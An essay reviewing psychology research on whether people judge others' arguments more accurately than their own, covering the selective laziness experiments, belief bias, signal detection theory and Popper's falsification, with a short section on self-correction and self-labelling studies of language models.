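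In the extra stage of the second experiment, participants gave a quick, intuitive answer to each problem. They then saw the problem again and wrote an argument for their answer, which they could change. In the first experiment, people might have done better at the end only because they were looking at the problem for a second time. In the second experiment, participants had their second look while writing their arguments, and the share of people in the main analysis with the right answer fell from 53% to 43%.

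The extra stage also shows that people did little to check their own reasoning. They changed 20% of their wrong answers and 24% of their right ones. If they had tested their arguments while writing them, they should have given up wrong answers more often, so writing an argument did not help them tell whether their answer was correct.

### How good the judgements were

Most of the rise in correct answers, from 41% to 62% in the first experiment and from 43% to 64% in the second, came from the switch itself rather than from criticism, because the researchers had given the valid answer to everyone who had been wrong. If all the participants had ignored the arguments and kept the answer shown on the screen as theirs, 59% would have been right at the end of the first experiment and 57% at the end of the second.

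The rejections are better evidence. If people had rejected the same share of arguments regardless of quality, about 51% would have reached the right answer in each experiment. More than that did, so people showed some ability to tell good arguments from bad, whereas they had shown none while writing. But the improvement was modest. In the first experiment, 59% of all the arguments supported an invalid answer, compared with 70% of the rejected ones. A rejection by one of these participants is therefore only weak evidence against an argument. The researchers describe their participants as critical "without being overly critical", which seems generous given that they rejected more than four in ten of their own valid arguments.

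Some of these rejections may have had little to do with the arguments. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (2018) reports a later experiment in which the same four researchers used the switch in a task without any arguments. Participants estimated life expectancy in eight countries and then saw each of their estimates beside another person's. On one question, the researchers labelled a made-up estimate as the participant's and the participant's real estimate as the other person's. People who hadn't noticed moved, on average, only 39% of the way from the made-up estimate towards their real one. In three further versions of the experiment, they moved between 22% and 29% of the way, and asking them to hurry made no difference.

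People evidently stick to an answer just because they believe it is theirs. In the logic experiments, this habit would lead them to reject a "stranger's" argument without finding anything wrong with it. But if everyone has the habit to the same degree, it can't explain why they rejected invalid arguments more often than valid ones.

Another possibility is that people judged the answers and ignored the arguments. On the switched problem they saw a right answer and a wrong answer together, and might have picked the right one by comparing the two, without reading the explanation. When they wrote their own arguments, the researchers had reminded them only of their own answer. A group shown both answers with no explanation could have ruled this out, but the researchers didn't include one. The experiments show that people can improve on their answer when they meet a rival one, but not for certain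 that they found the flaw in an argument, which is what Farrell needs his critics to do.

### The people who noticed

The results exclude everyone who noticed the switch, about half of each sample, and people who had solved the switched problem were more likely to notice. In the first experiment, 64% of those who had solved it said they had noticed, compared with 41% of those who had got it wrong. In the second, the figures were 61% and 30%. The remaining participants were therefore below average at these problems. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a Discover magazine article about the study, offers the sceptical interpretation that some participants weren't paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers.

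Inattention could bias the results as well as add noise. Someone who clicks through the experiment carelessly is likely to get the problem wrong the first time, and then to keep whatever answer they are told is theirs, which counts as rejecting their own argument. Careless people would therefore reject many invalid arguments, while careful people, who had mostly been right, would recognise good reasoning when they saw it again. This could produce the gap between 66% and 41% even if nobody judged arguments more strictly than before.

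The other four problems count against this explanation. On these, people who had been wrong saw a valid argument for the right answer, so if they had carelessly kept their own answers, they would have rejected many valid arguments. But on most of these problems, participants also rejected invalid arguments more often than valid ones, whether or not they noticed the switch. Carelessness may have inflated the gap on the switched problem, but it can't easily account for both results.

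Another doubt is whether the remaining participants were really fooled. Grassi and colleagues suspected that many people in choice blindness experiments notice the swap and keep quiet. They showed 41 people pairs of colour photographs, asked which was more beautiful, and eight times presented the wrong one as the participant's choice. The participants objected to 56% of the swaps. Afterwards they correctly picked out 83% of the swaps they had let pass, and their pupils had also widened at those swaps, which usually indicates surprise. Some had assumed they had pressed the wrong key, and others that the swaps were part of the experiment. When another 23 people judged black-and-white photographs of faces, which are harder to remember, they later picked out only 29% of the swaps they had let pass.

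This is a serious problem for studies that count only spontaneous objections. It is less serious for Trouche and colleagues, who described the trick to every participant, asked directly whether they had noticed it, and excluded those who said they had. Participants might still have denied noticing for fear of losing their pay. In the second experiment, the researchers promised half of them payment whatever they answered, and that half was no more likely to admit noticing than the rest.

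Other participants may have half remembered giving a different answer but trusted the screen over their memory. That would fit with *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, which found that people report more swaps when the experimenter seems unreliable. Trusting the screen would do little to weaken the result here, since those participants would still believe the argument was a stranger's.

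### Authorship and disagreement

When the researchers passed Ruth's argument off as a stranger's, they also told her that she had given a different answer. The argument therefore seemed to be both someone else's and opposed to her own answer, and either change could have made her judge it more strictly.

Trouche and colleagues did not include the two further groups of participants needed to separate the effect of thinking an argument is someone else's from the effect of disagreeing with its answer. One group would see their own argument presented as a stranger's, with a correct reminder that they had given the same answer. The other would recognise the argument as their own after coming to believe a different answer.

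They think that people check an argument closely when they disagree with its conclusion and lightly when they accept it, whoever wrote it. On this view, people are easy on their own arguments because they nearly always agree with them. This fits older research on belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. In the philosophy journal *Teorema*, Mercier and Sperber (2019) mention an experiment in which people evaluated equally strong arguments from sources they either trusted or distrusted a great deal. The source did not seem to affect their evaluations. The experiment compared one stranger with another, so it doesn't show that people would treat their own arguments like a stranger's, but it does suggest that who makes an argument matters less than one might expect.

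The experiments are compatible with both explanations, and Farrell's advice depends on which is right. If people become careful only when they disagree, a colleague who favours hiring juniors will be nearly as easy on Ruth's memo as Ruth was, so she ought to take it to Omar. If they become careful whenever an argument is somebody else's, she could show it to almost anyone. She might do better with the friendly colleague, who shares her aims and will raise fewer irrelevant objections, as Quiggin's experience suggested.

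The experiments also involved unusually mild disagreement. Participants defended an answer they had never given, to a puzzle they had little reason to care about, against a person who didn't exist. Omar, by contrast, has wanted a senior engineer for months. Edwards and Smith found that people with strong feelings produced more refutations and repeated themselves more, so it is risky to assume that committed opponents tell good arguments from bad as well as these participants did, let alone better.

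Nobody appears to have published a direct replication in the decade since. The second experiment repeated the main result, but the same team ran it, and the evidence for a difference between valid and invalid arguments comes from a total of 194 people. The finding is plausible and fits the theory well, but it deserves less confidence than a result that several independent groups have confirmed.

### The same test on language models

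Researchers have run similar tests on language models, the programs behind chatbots. The only indication a model has of who wrote a passage is the text it receives, so researchers can change the label without losing half of their sample to people who remember. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same mistake either in a user's message or in the model's own reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. Across the 14 models in the main test, all open-source and without special training to reason at length before answering, the success rate was on average 64.5% lower when the mistake was in the model's own reply. At that rate, a model that recovered from 80% of a user's mistakes would recover from only 28% of the same mistakes in its own reply. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested nine models on up to three kinds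 of problem each, giving 12 combinations of model and problem. In 10 of the 12, moving an identical wrong claim from the model's reasoning to another place, such as a user's message, significantly increased how often the model pointed out the mistake, by between 23 and 93 percentage points. But the models had often worked out the right answer without mentioning the mistake, and the new label made no significant difference to their final answers.

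Models trained to reason at length show much less of this. Tsui found that the gap was small in such models and sometimes reversed, and in a small check by Chen and colleagues, one of them, DeepSeek-R1, pointed out every mistake under every label. Newer models still favour work labelled as their own. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, rate sets of story ideas. All ten gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own than to sets labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had really chosen the ideas. But a model can favour an answer and still correct its mistakes. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, found that 40 model versions rated the same text about a tenth of a point higher, on a seven-point scale, when the label named the model itself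 as the author. When 34 versions were given wrong answers to correct, every version corrected all of them under either label.

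## Whether disagreement sharpens judgement or only makes it harsher

Anyone can catch more bad arguments by rejecting more arguments. A reader who rejected everything would catch all the bad ones, but her verdicts would be useless. Farrell's argument therefore depends on disagreement making Ruth better at telling Omar's good arguments from his bad ones, not just tougher on all of them.

Much of the research on opposing arguments can't show whether disagreement sharpens judgement, because the researchers had no independent measure of which arguments were good. Edwards and Smith found that people rated opposing arguments about half as strong as those they agreed with, but not whether the arguments they marked down were actually weak. Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026), in *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, likewise found that British adults rated identical arguments about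 immigration as stronger when they agreed with them. To measure how well people tell good arguments from bad ones, researchers need arguments whose quality they know in advance, which are easiest to find in logic.

### Believable and unbelievable conclusions

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. In 1983 Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard gave people syllogisms that varied in validity and in how believable their conclusions were. One valid syllogism had the premises that no cigarettes are inexpensive and that some addictive things are inexpensive, and the conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" throughout keeps the argument valid but changes the conclusion to "some cigarettes are not addictive".

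Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, give the shares of arguments that people accepted as valid:

| Conclusion | Valid arguments accepted | Invalid arguments accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 92% | 92% | 0 points |
| Unbelievable | 46% | 8% | 38 points |

When the conclusion was believable, people accepted nearly every argument, whether or not it was valid. When it was unbelievable, they accepted far fewer arguments, but many more of the valid than of the invalid ones. Evans and his colleagues suggested that people accept believable conclusions without reasoning about the argument, and reason only when they don't believe the conclusion. Later experiments regularly found the same pattern, and for decades most theories of belief bias assumed that disbelief makes people reason better.

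This result looks like strong support for Farrell's view. But disbelief also halved the share of valid arguments that people accepted, so they had certainly become stricter, and strictness alone can widen the gap in acceptance between valid and invalid arguments.

### Separating discrimination from strictness

Psychologists use signal detection theory to distinguish sharper judgement from harsher judgement. The theory assumes that every argument strikes a person as more or less strong. Good arguments seem stronger on average, but impressions vary, so some bad arguments seem stronger than some good ones. On a graph, the impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for good arguments and one for bad. The person accepts any argument that seems stronger than a certain level, called the response criterion.

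Discrimination is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Its symbol is d', pronounced "d-prime". Researchers can't observe people's impressions, but they can work out the distance from the share of good arguments a person accepts (the hit rate) and the share of bad ones (the false alarm rate):

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(69%) is 0.5, z(93%) is 1.5 and z(31%) is −0.5. Someone with a d' of 0 can't tell good arguments from bad at all. Someone with a d' of 1 who sees one good and one bad argument side by side will pick the good one 76% of the time.

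Suppose Ruth has a d' of 1 whatever she reads, and changes only her criterion:

| Ruth's criterion | Good arguments accepted | Bad arguments accepted | Gap | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 93% | 69% | 24 points | 1 |
| Strict | 69% | 31% | 38 points | 1 |
| Very strict | 31% | 7% | 24 points | 1 |

If Ruth is lenient with arguments for her own plan and strict with Omar's, the gap grows from 24 points to 38, so she seems to judge Omar's arguments better even though her ability is the same.

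Strictness can still be useful. If half of all arguments are good, Ruth's verdicts are right 62% of the time when she is lenient, 69% when she is strict, and 62% when she is very strict. People who start out too lenient therefore become more accurate when disagreement makes them stricter, up to a point.

Ruth's strictness also affects how likely her objections are to be right. When she is lenient, an argument she rejects has an 82% chance of being bad. The chance falls to 69% when she is strict and 57% when she is very strict. If the only effect of disagreement is to make people stricter, Omar will get more objections from Ruth than from a friend who judges equally well, but each one is less likely to be right. Her approval, however, is stronger evidence than the friend's that an argument is good. This is nearly the reverse of Farrell's view that the criticisms themselves are what we can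 rely on.

### The dispute over syllogisms

The 1983 results give a d' of 0 for believable conclusions and about 1.3 for unbelievable ones, which does not look like a mere change in strictness. But this was one experiment, and the calculation pools all the participants' answers. Later researchers mostly compared the gaps in acceptance rates, the comparison that misled us about Ruth.

In 2010 Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit argued that this method had produced a false finding. They asked people how confident they were in each verdict. Each level of confidence works like a separate criterion, so the ratings show how hit rates and false alarm rates rise together as a person becomes more lenient. Signal detection theory predicts that these pairs of rates will lie on a curve, and they did. The pairs for believable and unbelievable conclusions lay on the same curve, like the three rows for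 Ruth. Dube and his colleagues concluded that believability changes how readily people accept arguments, but not how well they tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

Karl Christoph Klauer and David Kellen replied in 2011 by defending a model in which a person either recognises whether an argument is valid or guesses. Suppose Ruth recognises whether an argument is valid 40% of the time and guesses the rest of the time. If she guesses "valid" half the time, she accepts 70% of valid arguments and 30% of invalid ones. If she guesses "valid" three-quarters of the time, she accepts 85% and 45%. The gap is 40 points in both cases, so under this model a wider gap does mean better judgement. Klauer and Kellen reanalysed old data and found that their model fitted better than signal detection theory when people had only answered "valid" or "invalid", as they had in most experiments.

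Researchers who used signal detection theory also disagreed about why people accept believable arguments more often. People might demand less of these arguments, or the arguments might strike them as stronger. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, tried to separate these explanations by varying believability between groups as well as within one group. They argued that the difference between groups should appear only if people were changing their demands, and it did appear. Discrimination between valid and invalid arguments did not change in either experiment. For Farrell it matters little which explanation is right, because people don't become better judges under either.

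Kellen and Dube, who had been on opposite sides of the earlier dispute, both worked on the meta-analysis by Trippas and colleagues. It combined the individual answers of 993 people in 22 studies and allowed for differences between people and between types of syllogism. Ignoring such differences can distort the result. For example, two people might both have a d' of 1, though one accepts 84% of valid and 50% of invalid arguments and the other accepts 31% and 7%. Averaging their rates gives 57% and 28%, which correspond to a d' of only 0.76.

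On a version of d', people scored 0.62 with believable conclusions and 0.67 with unbelievable ones. The researchers calculated that a difference of practically zero was about seven times more probable after they had seen the data than before. The estimates are not very precise, and the same analysis gives a 68% chance that people did at least slightly better with unbelievable conclusions. But it suggests that an average improvement anywhere near as large as the one in the 1983 figures is unlikely.

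Trippas and colleagues also ran their own experiment, which bears on whether people are especially good at finding faults. They showed 125 people abstract syllogisms side by side and asked them to pick out either the only valid one or the only invalid one. The participants were no better at spotting the invalid argument than the valid one. With two to choose from, they found the valid argument 64% of the time and the invalid one 60% of the time. Their scores for the two tasks were also close with three or four to choose from.

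### Who reasons better about what they disbelieve

An average effect of nearly zero can result from opposite effects in different people. Trippas and colleagues looked again at their largest study, in which 182 people had also answered three trick questions. One asks how long 5 workers need to make 5 widgets if 100 workers make 100 widgets in 100 days. The right answer is 100 days, because each worker takes 100 days to make one widget, but the tempting answer is 5.

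| | d' with believable conclusions | d' with unbelievable conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at least one trick question (111 people) | 0.91 | 1.38 |
| Solved none (71 people) | 0.55 | 0.49 |

People who had solved at least one trick question judged arguments clearly better when they didn't believe the conclusions. Their scores imply that, if they saw a valid and an invalid argument side by side, they would pick the valid one about 84% of the time when the conclusions were unbelievable and 74% when they were believable. People who had solved none did no better with unbelievable conclusions, and perhaps slightly worse.

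One possible explanation is that careful thinkers respond to an unbelievable conclusion by looking for a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion false. If they find one, the argument is invalid. Other people may not look, and may simply find strange statements harder to think about.

This is the best evidence for Farrell in the research on syllogisms. It comes from one study, but Trippas had earlier found a similar difference between people of higher and lower cognitive ability. If careful reasoners gain the most from disbelief, the selective laziness experiments may have understated the improvement, because they excluded the people who noticed the switch, who tended to be better reasoners.

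### Opinions that people hold

Nobody campaigns for the view that some cigarettes are not addictive, so finding it absurd is different from disagreeing with someone about it. People may reason differently when defending an opinion they care about.

Wolfe and Kurby tested students with clear opinions on whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children and whether violent television causes real violence. The students read 40 one-sentence arguments on these subjects and were told to judge only whether the reason supported the claim. It did in half of the arguments. In the others it was irrelevant, as in the argument that television violence causes real violence because children who watch it often comment on the shows.

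In three experiments, with 40, 118 and 173 students, Wolfe and Kurby found that students accepted both sound and unsound arguments more readily when they agreed with the claim. They found no difference in d', a measure of how well the students distinguished sound arguments from unsound ones. The second experiment included students with neutral opinions, who were no better or worse at this than the others.

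The third experiment does not support the idea that good reasoners gain more from disagreement. Students who scored higher on law school admission questions discriminated better overall, but the correlation was about as strong for arguments they agreed with (0.26 and 0.25 on the two subjects) as for arguments they disagreed with (0.29 and 0.21). Careful people may look for counterexamples when a conclusion is absurd, but not when it is merely the other side's opinion. The tests of reasoning also differed, so the two results may not conflict.

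Wolfe and Kurby measured strictness with a number called C, which is zero when the criterion lies midway between the two bell curves and positive when it is stricter. In the third experiment, C averaged about 0.2 on both subjects. Half of the arguments were sound, so the best setting was zero, and the students were already somewhat too strict. Disagreement made them stricter still, which probably made them slightly less accurate. People who accept almost every believable syllogism, by contrast, could become much more accurate by being stricter.

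One-sentence arguments with irrelevant reasons differ greatly from real political debate. The psychologists Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann used longer arguments in the three experiments reported in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (2025). People first rated eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal, from extremely false to extremely true. They then read one argument about each claim and rated it on a six-point scale from extremely bad to extremely good. The good arguments summarised material from a website that presents both sides of political questions. In the first two experiments, the bad arguments relied on fallacies, such as circular reasoning or an appeal to what most people think. The third compared good arguments with appeals to authority and with inconsistent arguments, in which a point against the conclusion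 appeared between points in its favour.

People rated the good arguments higher, but their own opinions affected the ratings more. *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) reports that belief had about 2.5 times the effect of quality in an earlier experiment. The researchers then tested the three kinds of argument on 152 Americans. Ratings were 1.95 points higher on the six-point scale when people completely accepted a claim than when they completely rejected it, and 1.45 points higher for good arguments than for appeals to authority. In a later experiment with 112 people, described in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025), belief made a difference of 1.2 points, while good arguments scored 0.68 points higher than inconsistent ones.

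These comparisons do not prove that belief generally matters more than quality, because they set the most extreme opinions possible against arguments that were flawed but far from the worst imaginable. If the bad arguments had been gibberish, quality would have had a much larger effect.

It matters more for Farrell whether disagreement changes the gap between people's ratings of good and bad arguments, and neither experiment found a detectable change. People rated good arguments higher than bad ones by about the same number of points whether or not they agreed with the conclusion. Disagreement lowered their ratings of both.

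One analysis even went against Farrell. In *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (2023), Deans-Browne and Singmann reduced each rating to "good" or "bad" and applied signal detection theory. They found that the more strongly people believed a claim, the better they told good arguments for it from bad ones. An ordinary analysis of the same ratings found no such effect. The researchers suspect that the results differ because signal detection theory doesn't treat equal gaps between acceptance rates as equal. If a person accepts 93% of good arguments and 69% of bad ones, the gap of 24 points gives a d' (the theory's measure of discrimination) of 1. If they accept 62% and 38%, the same gap gives only about 0.6. So if people accept nearly all the good arguments for what they believe, the same gap will look like better judgement. The result is too fragile to show that agreement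 improves judgement, but it gives no sign that disagreement does.

Factors other than disagreement do seem to be associated with being better at telling strong arguments from weak ones. *Simple Logic Warnings Improve Climate Argumentation Across Prior Beliefs and Political Identities* reports three studies with a total of 3,000 people. Participants usually judged climate arguments mainly by their prior beliefs, but a brief warning about possible fallacies helped them distinguish weak arguments from strong ones. Surrounding the arguments with partisan attacks did not make people reason worse, and even led them to give lower ratings to arguments for their own view. In an experiment with 308 people, Montez and Harwood (2025), in *Facilitating and Hindering Accurate Perceptions of Argument Strength*, found that people who were more aware that they might be wrong were better at distinguishing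 strong political arguments from weak ones. How carefully and modestly someone thinks may therefore be a better sign of a good critic than how strongly they disagree.

### Selective laziness in terms of d'

In the first selective laziness experiment, people who mistook their own arguments for a stranger's accepted 59% of the valid ones and 34% of the invalid ones. In the second, they accepted 57% and 31%. The same formula gives a d' of about 0.63 for the first experiment and 0.68 for the second, close to the average for ordinary syllogisms. People with these scores would pick the better of two arguments about two times in three.

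The second experiment also shows how people did while writing their arguments, when they could still change their first answer. They kept 76% of their right answers and 80% of their wrong ones, for a d' of about −0.1. At face value, they could not tell right answers from wrong ones while writing, and their d' rose by about 0.8 when they judged the same arguments presented as a stranger's. They also became much stricter, with C rising by about 0.9, from roughly −0.8 to roughly 0.2.

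Trouche and colleagues had very few judgements to analyse, because each person judged only one switched argument. A rough 95% interval for d' runs from 0.1 to 1.1 in the first experiment and from 0.1 to 1.2 in the second. Combining the two gives an interval of 0.3 to 1.0, so we can be fairly confident that the rejections were not random. The evidence that people became harsher is much firmer than the evidence that they became better judges, because the interval for the increase in strictness runs from about 0.5 to 1.3, while the one for the improvement between writing and judging runs from about zero to 1.6.

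The data are also not ideal for calculating d'. Normally, d' measures how well one person distinguishes good arguments from bad ones. Here, different people judged the valid and invalid arguments, and those who judged a valid argument had solved that problem themselves. Keeping an answer while writing also differs somewhat from accepting someone else's argument.

A much larger experiment could narrow the intervals. With this design, researchers would need more than 2,000 usable judgements to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.3 in d', and the second experiment produced 172 across its two stages. Studies of syllogisms avoid this problem by having each person judge dozens of arguments, but that is hard to do here because the trick stops working once people suspect it.

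## When a refutation tells more than a confirmation

Even if Ruth could judge Omar's arguments perfectly, her objections would help the firm only if they were relevant to whom it should hire. Many people assume that refuting a claim teaches more than supporting one, an idea that owes much of its reputation to the philosopher Karl Popper.

### Popper's asymmetry

In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Popper argued that observations can contradict a universal law but can't prove one. However many white swans we have seen, it doesn't follow that all swans are white, whereas a single black swan proves that they aren't. He also denied that successful predictions make a law even probable. He held that a law is more informative the more it rules out, so the laws at greatest risk of refutation are the most informative.

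The asymmetry depends on the form of the claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* uses the example "unicorns exist". One unicorn would prove this true, but nobody can definitively show that it is false, because there might always be a unicorn somewhere else. Most claims people argue about are neither universal laws nor bare statements that something exists. For example, "Two junior engineers usually get more done than one senior engineer" can survive several counterexamples, so Popper's logic supports Farrell less than it first seems to.

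Popper admitted that people can always evade a refutation, for instance by redefining "swan" to exclude black birds. He proposed that scientists adopt methods that rule out such evasions.

Some evasions are reasonable, however. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains, the physicist Pierre Duhem argued that nobody can test a hypothesis in isolation. To derive a prediction, scientists also have to make assumptions about their instruments, the surrounding conditions and much else. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but scientists can't tell which from the experiment alone. For example, physicists who thought that light consists of particles expected it to travel faster in water than in air, and an experiment by Léon Foucault indicated the opposite. Duhem thought they could have kept the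 particle theory and changed their assumptions about how water acts on the particles.

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended this point to all knowledge. Someone who expects brick houses on Elm Street and sees none may be wrong about the houses, about what brick looks like, or about being on Elm Street.

Astronomers have blamed failed predictions on auxiliary assumptions, with mixed results. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, they questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it doesn't exist. This time the error was in Newton's theory, and Einstein's replaced it.

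In *Demystifying Underdetermination*, the philosopher Larry Laudan complained that writers had drawn conclusions from this problem that don't follow. A person could keep a hypothesis after a failed prediction, but that doesn't mean keeping it is as reasonable as giving it up. How reasonable it is depends on how much one trusts the auxiliary assumptions.

Suppose a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true. Its prediction is certain to succeed if both the hypothesis and the auxiliary assumptions are true, and otherwise succeeds half the time. An experimenter who is 90% sure of the assumptions should expect the prediction to fail 5% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 50% of the time if it is false. A failure therefore lowers the hypothesis's probability to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50), or 9%. An experimenter who is only 50% sure of the assumptions should expect the prediction to fail 25% of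 the time even if the hypothesis is true, so a failure lowers the probability only to 33%.

### How scientists treat unexpected results

Molecular biologists seem to blame the method for most results that differ from their predictions. For *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein, Green and Dunbar, 2004), Kevin Dunbar sat in on meetings at three leading laboratories at an American university. In the 12 meetings that he and his colleagues analysed, the scientists discussed 417 results, 223 of which were not what they had predicted. They blamed the method for 196 of these, suspecting such things as a wrong incubation temperature, and offered a theoretical explanation for only 27.

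The scientists followed up 154 of the unexpected results, and 84 recurred. They now offered theoretical explanations for 51 of those 84 (61%), compared with 12% of the unexpected results earlier.

The scientists had good reason to be suspicious, because 70 of the 154 results did not recur. Interviews indicated that they were cautious largely because they knew how often methods go wrong. Their caution resembled disconfirmation bias in that an expected result usually just led to the next planned experiment. Some of the expected results were presumably errors too, and the scientists were less likely to catch those.

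The same calculation shows why repeated failures should change their minds. If the experimenter is 50% sure of the assumptions, one failure lowers the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 33%, and a second lowers it to 20%. This holds only if the assumptions can fail independently in each attempt. If the laboratory uses the same contaminated chemical both times, the second failure adds little evidence against the hypothesis.

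Fugelsang and his colleagues found that the 32 paid participants in their experiment also needed repeated evidence to overcome a theory. The participants read about a red pill and then saw 40 cases, one at a time, of people who had taken either that pill or a blue one. They rated on a five-point scale how likely it was that the red pill caused happiness. Happiness was 70 percentage points more common with the red pill than with the blue one in the strong data, and 30 points more common in the weak data.

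When participants had read a plausible account of how the pill could work, their ratings were about two points higher for the strong data than for the weak data. The gap was only 1.3 points when they had read an account in which the pill had no way of affecting mood. The account made a significant difference to how much they responded to the data after 10, 20 and 30 cases, but not after all 40.

### Tests that people expect to pass

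The psychologist Peter Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, designed a puzzle that he thought required the willingness to refute one's own ideas that Popper advocated. He told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They had to discover the rule by writing down other sets of three numbers, and after each set he told them whether it fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

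The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Most students thought of a narrower rule, such as numbers going up by two, and tried sets like 8, 10, 12. Wason said each set fit the rule, because numbers that go up by two also increase. Only six students got the rule right on their first announcement. They had tried eight sets on average, including many that conflicted with ideas they had written down. The 22 who were wrong had tried fewer than four on average.

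Some students kept proposing a wrong rule after Wason had rejected it. One announced that the numbers went up by two, then that the middle number was the average of the other two. When Wason rejected that too, she tested three more sets and announced that the third number was the second plus the difference between the first two, which is the same rule in different words. She gave up after 45 minutes.

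Other students recovered quickly. Of the 13 who announced exactly one wrong rule, 10 announced the correct one on their next attempt and three announced no other rule. This suggests that people can benefit from hearing that they are wrong when their own tests haven't shown it. But Wason knew the answer. As he pointed out, in real life there is no authority to say whether a conclusion is correct, and Omar isn't one either.

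Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that the puzzle makes a sensible strategy look foolish. They call it a positive test when people try a case that they expect to fit, and a negative test when they try one that they expect not to fit. Either can refute a hypothesis, depending on how the hypothesis overlaps with the truth. If someone thinks that the numbers go up by two, there are five possibilities:

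| True rule | Can a positive test refute the hypothesis? | Can a negative test refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers (hypothesis too narrow) | No | Yes: 2, 4, 7 fits the rule |
| Consecutive even numbers (hypothesis too broad) | Yes: 1, 3, 5 doesn't fit | No |
| Three even numbers (partial overlap) | Yes: 1, 3, 5 doesn't fit | Yes: 4, 6, 2 fits |
| Decreasing numbers (no overlap, so impossible once 2, 4, 6 fits) | Yes: no such set fits | Yes: 3, 2, 1 fits |
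| Numbers going up by two (hypothesis correct) | No | No |

Wason had chosen a task from the first row, where positive tests are useless. In real life, people rarely know which row their problem falls in, but they can often guess which kind of test is more likely to reveal a mistake.

Suppose a disease affects 10 people in 1,000, and a doctor's theory picks out 10 people as victims, five of them correctly. If the doctor examines one of those 10, there is a 50% chance of refuting the theory by finding a healthy person. If the doctor examines one of the other 990, the chance of refuting it by finding a victim it missed is about 0.5%. Klayman and Ha showed that positive tests, which examine the cases a hypothesis picks out, are more likely to refute it whenever it concerns something uncommon and picks out about the right number of cases. They thought this was the usual situation.

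Ryan Tweney and his colleagues ran a version of the puzzle in which they said "DAX" for sets that fitted Wason's rule and "MED" for all others. People did much better, although they used even fewer negative tests. They treated DAX and MED as two rules and looked for examples of both. Something similar might happen if Ruth and Omar each looked for support for their own plan and then shared everything they found.

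A test can also achieve something other than what the person intended. Nickerson recounts an objection that N. E. Wetherick made to Wason's study in 1962. A student might try 3, 5, 7 to support the idea that the numbers go up by two, or to eliminate the idea that they must be even. If Wason says yes, the answer rules out the even-number idea in either case, even if the student never thought of it.

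### What a test is worth

We can use probability theory to measure how much we can learn from a test. Suppose Ruth and Omar agree that there is a 50% chance that two juniors would get more done than one senior engineer. They test this by looking up a similar firm that hired two juniors last year. Most of that firm's projects finish on time, so they think the juniors' project would have had a 95% chance of doing so if Ruth is right and an 80% chance if Omar is right.

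If the project finished on time, the probability that Ruth is right rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or 54%. If it was late, the probability falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 20%. A late finish therefore lowers the probability by 30 percentage points, while an on-time finish raises it by only four. Cases like this make refutation seem more instructive.

But the project will be late only one time in eight. Seven-eighths of 54% plus one-eighth of 20% is 50%, where they started. The average equals the starting confidence in every test, because if they expected the result to raise their confidence on average, they ought to be more confident already. The large, rare fall and the small, common rise each contribute 3.75 points to the average size of the change. Klayman and Ha showed that, in general, people should expect confirmations and refutations to change their beliefs by the same amount, once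 each change is weighted by its probability.

The size of each change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a result is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. It is about 1.2 for finishing on time (0.95 / 0.80) and one quarter for finishing late (0.05 / 0.20). Other tests give very different ratios:

| Prediction about the two juniors | Chance it comes true if Ruth is right | Chance if Omar is right | Confidence in Ruth's claim if it comes true | Confidence if it fails | Average change |
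|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They finished on time | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% | 7.5 points |
| They finished a month early | 20% | 5% | 80% | 46% | 7.5 points |
| They got more done than a senior engineer hired at the same time | 95% | 10% | 90% | 5% | 42.5 points |

Unlike the first prediction, the second will probably fail whoever is right, so Ruth and Omar would learn little from a failure but a lot from a confirmation. The more surprising result, whether a refutation or a confirmation, is the more informative one. With the third prediction, they will learn a great deal whatever happens.

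Popper's preference for bold theories makes sense in these terms. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, borrow an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. One forecaster predicts that it will rain in Turin on three days next month, and another names the three days. In a 30-day month, 4,060 patterns of rain would make the first forecaster right, but only one would make the second right. The second forecaster's success should impress us far more, because it would be so unlikely without a good theory.

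These numbers don't depend on why anyone ran the test. The late project counts just as much against Ruth's claim whether she looked it up hoping to be right or Omar looked it up hoping to prove her wrong.

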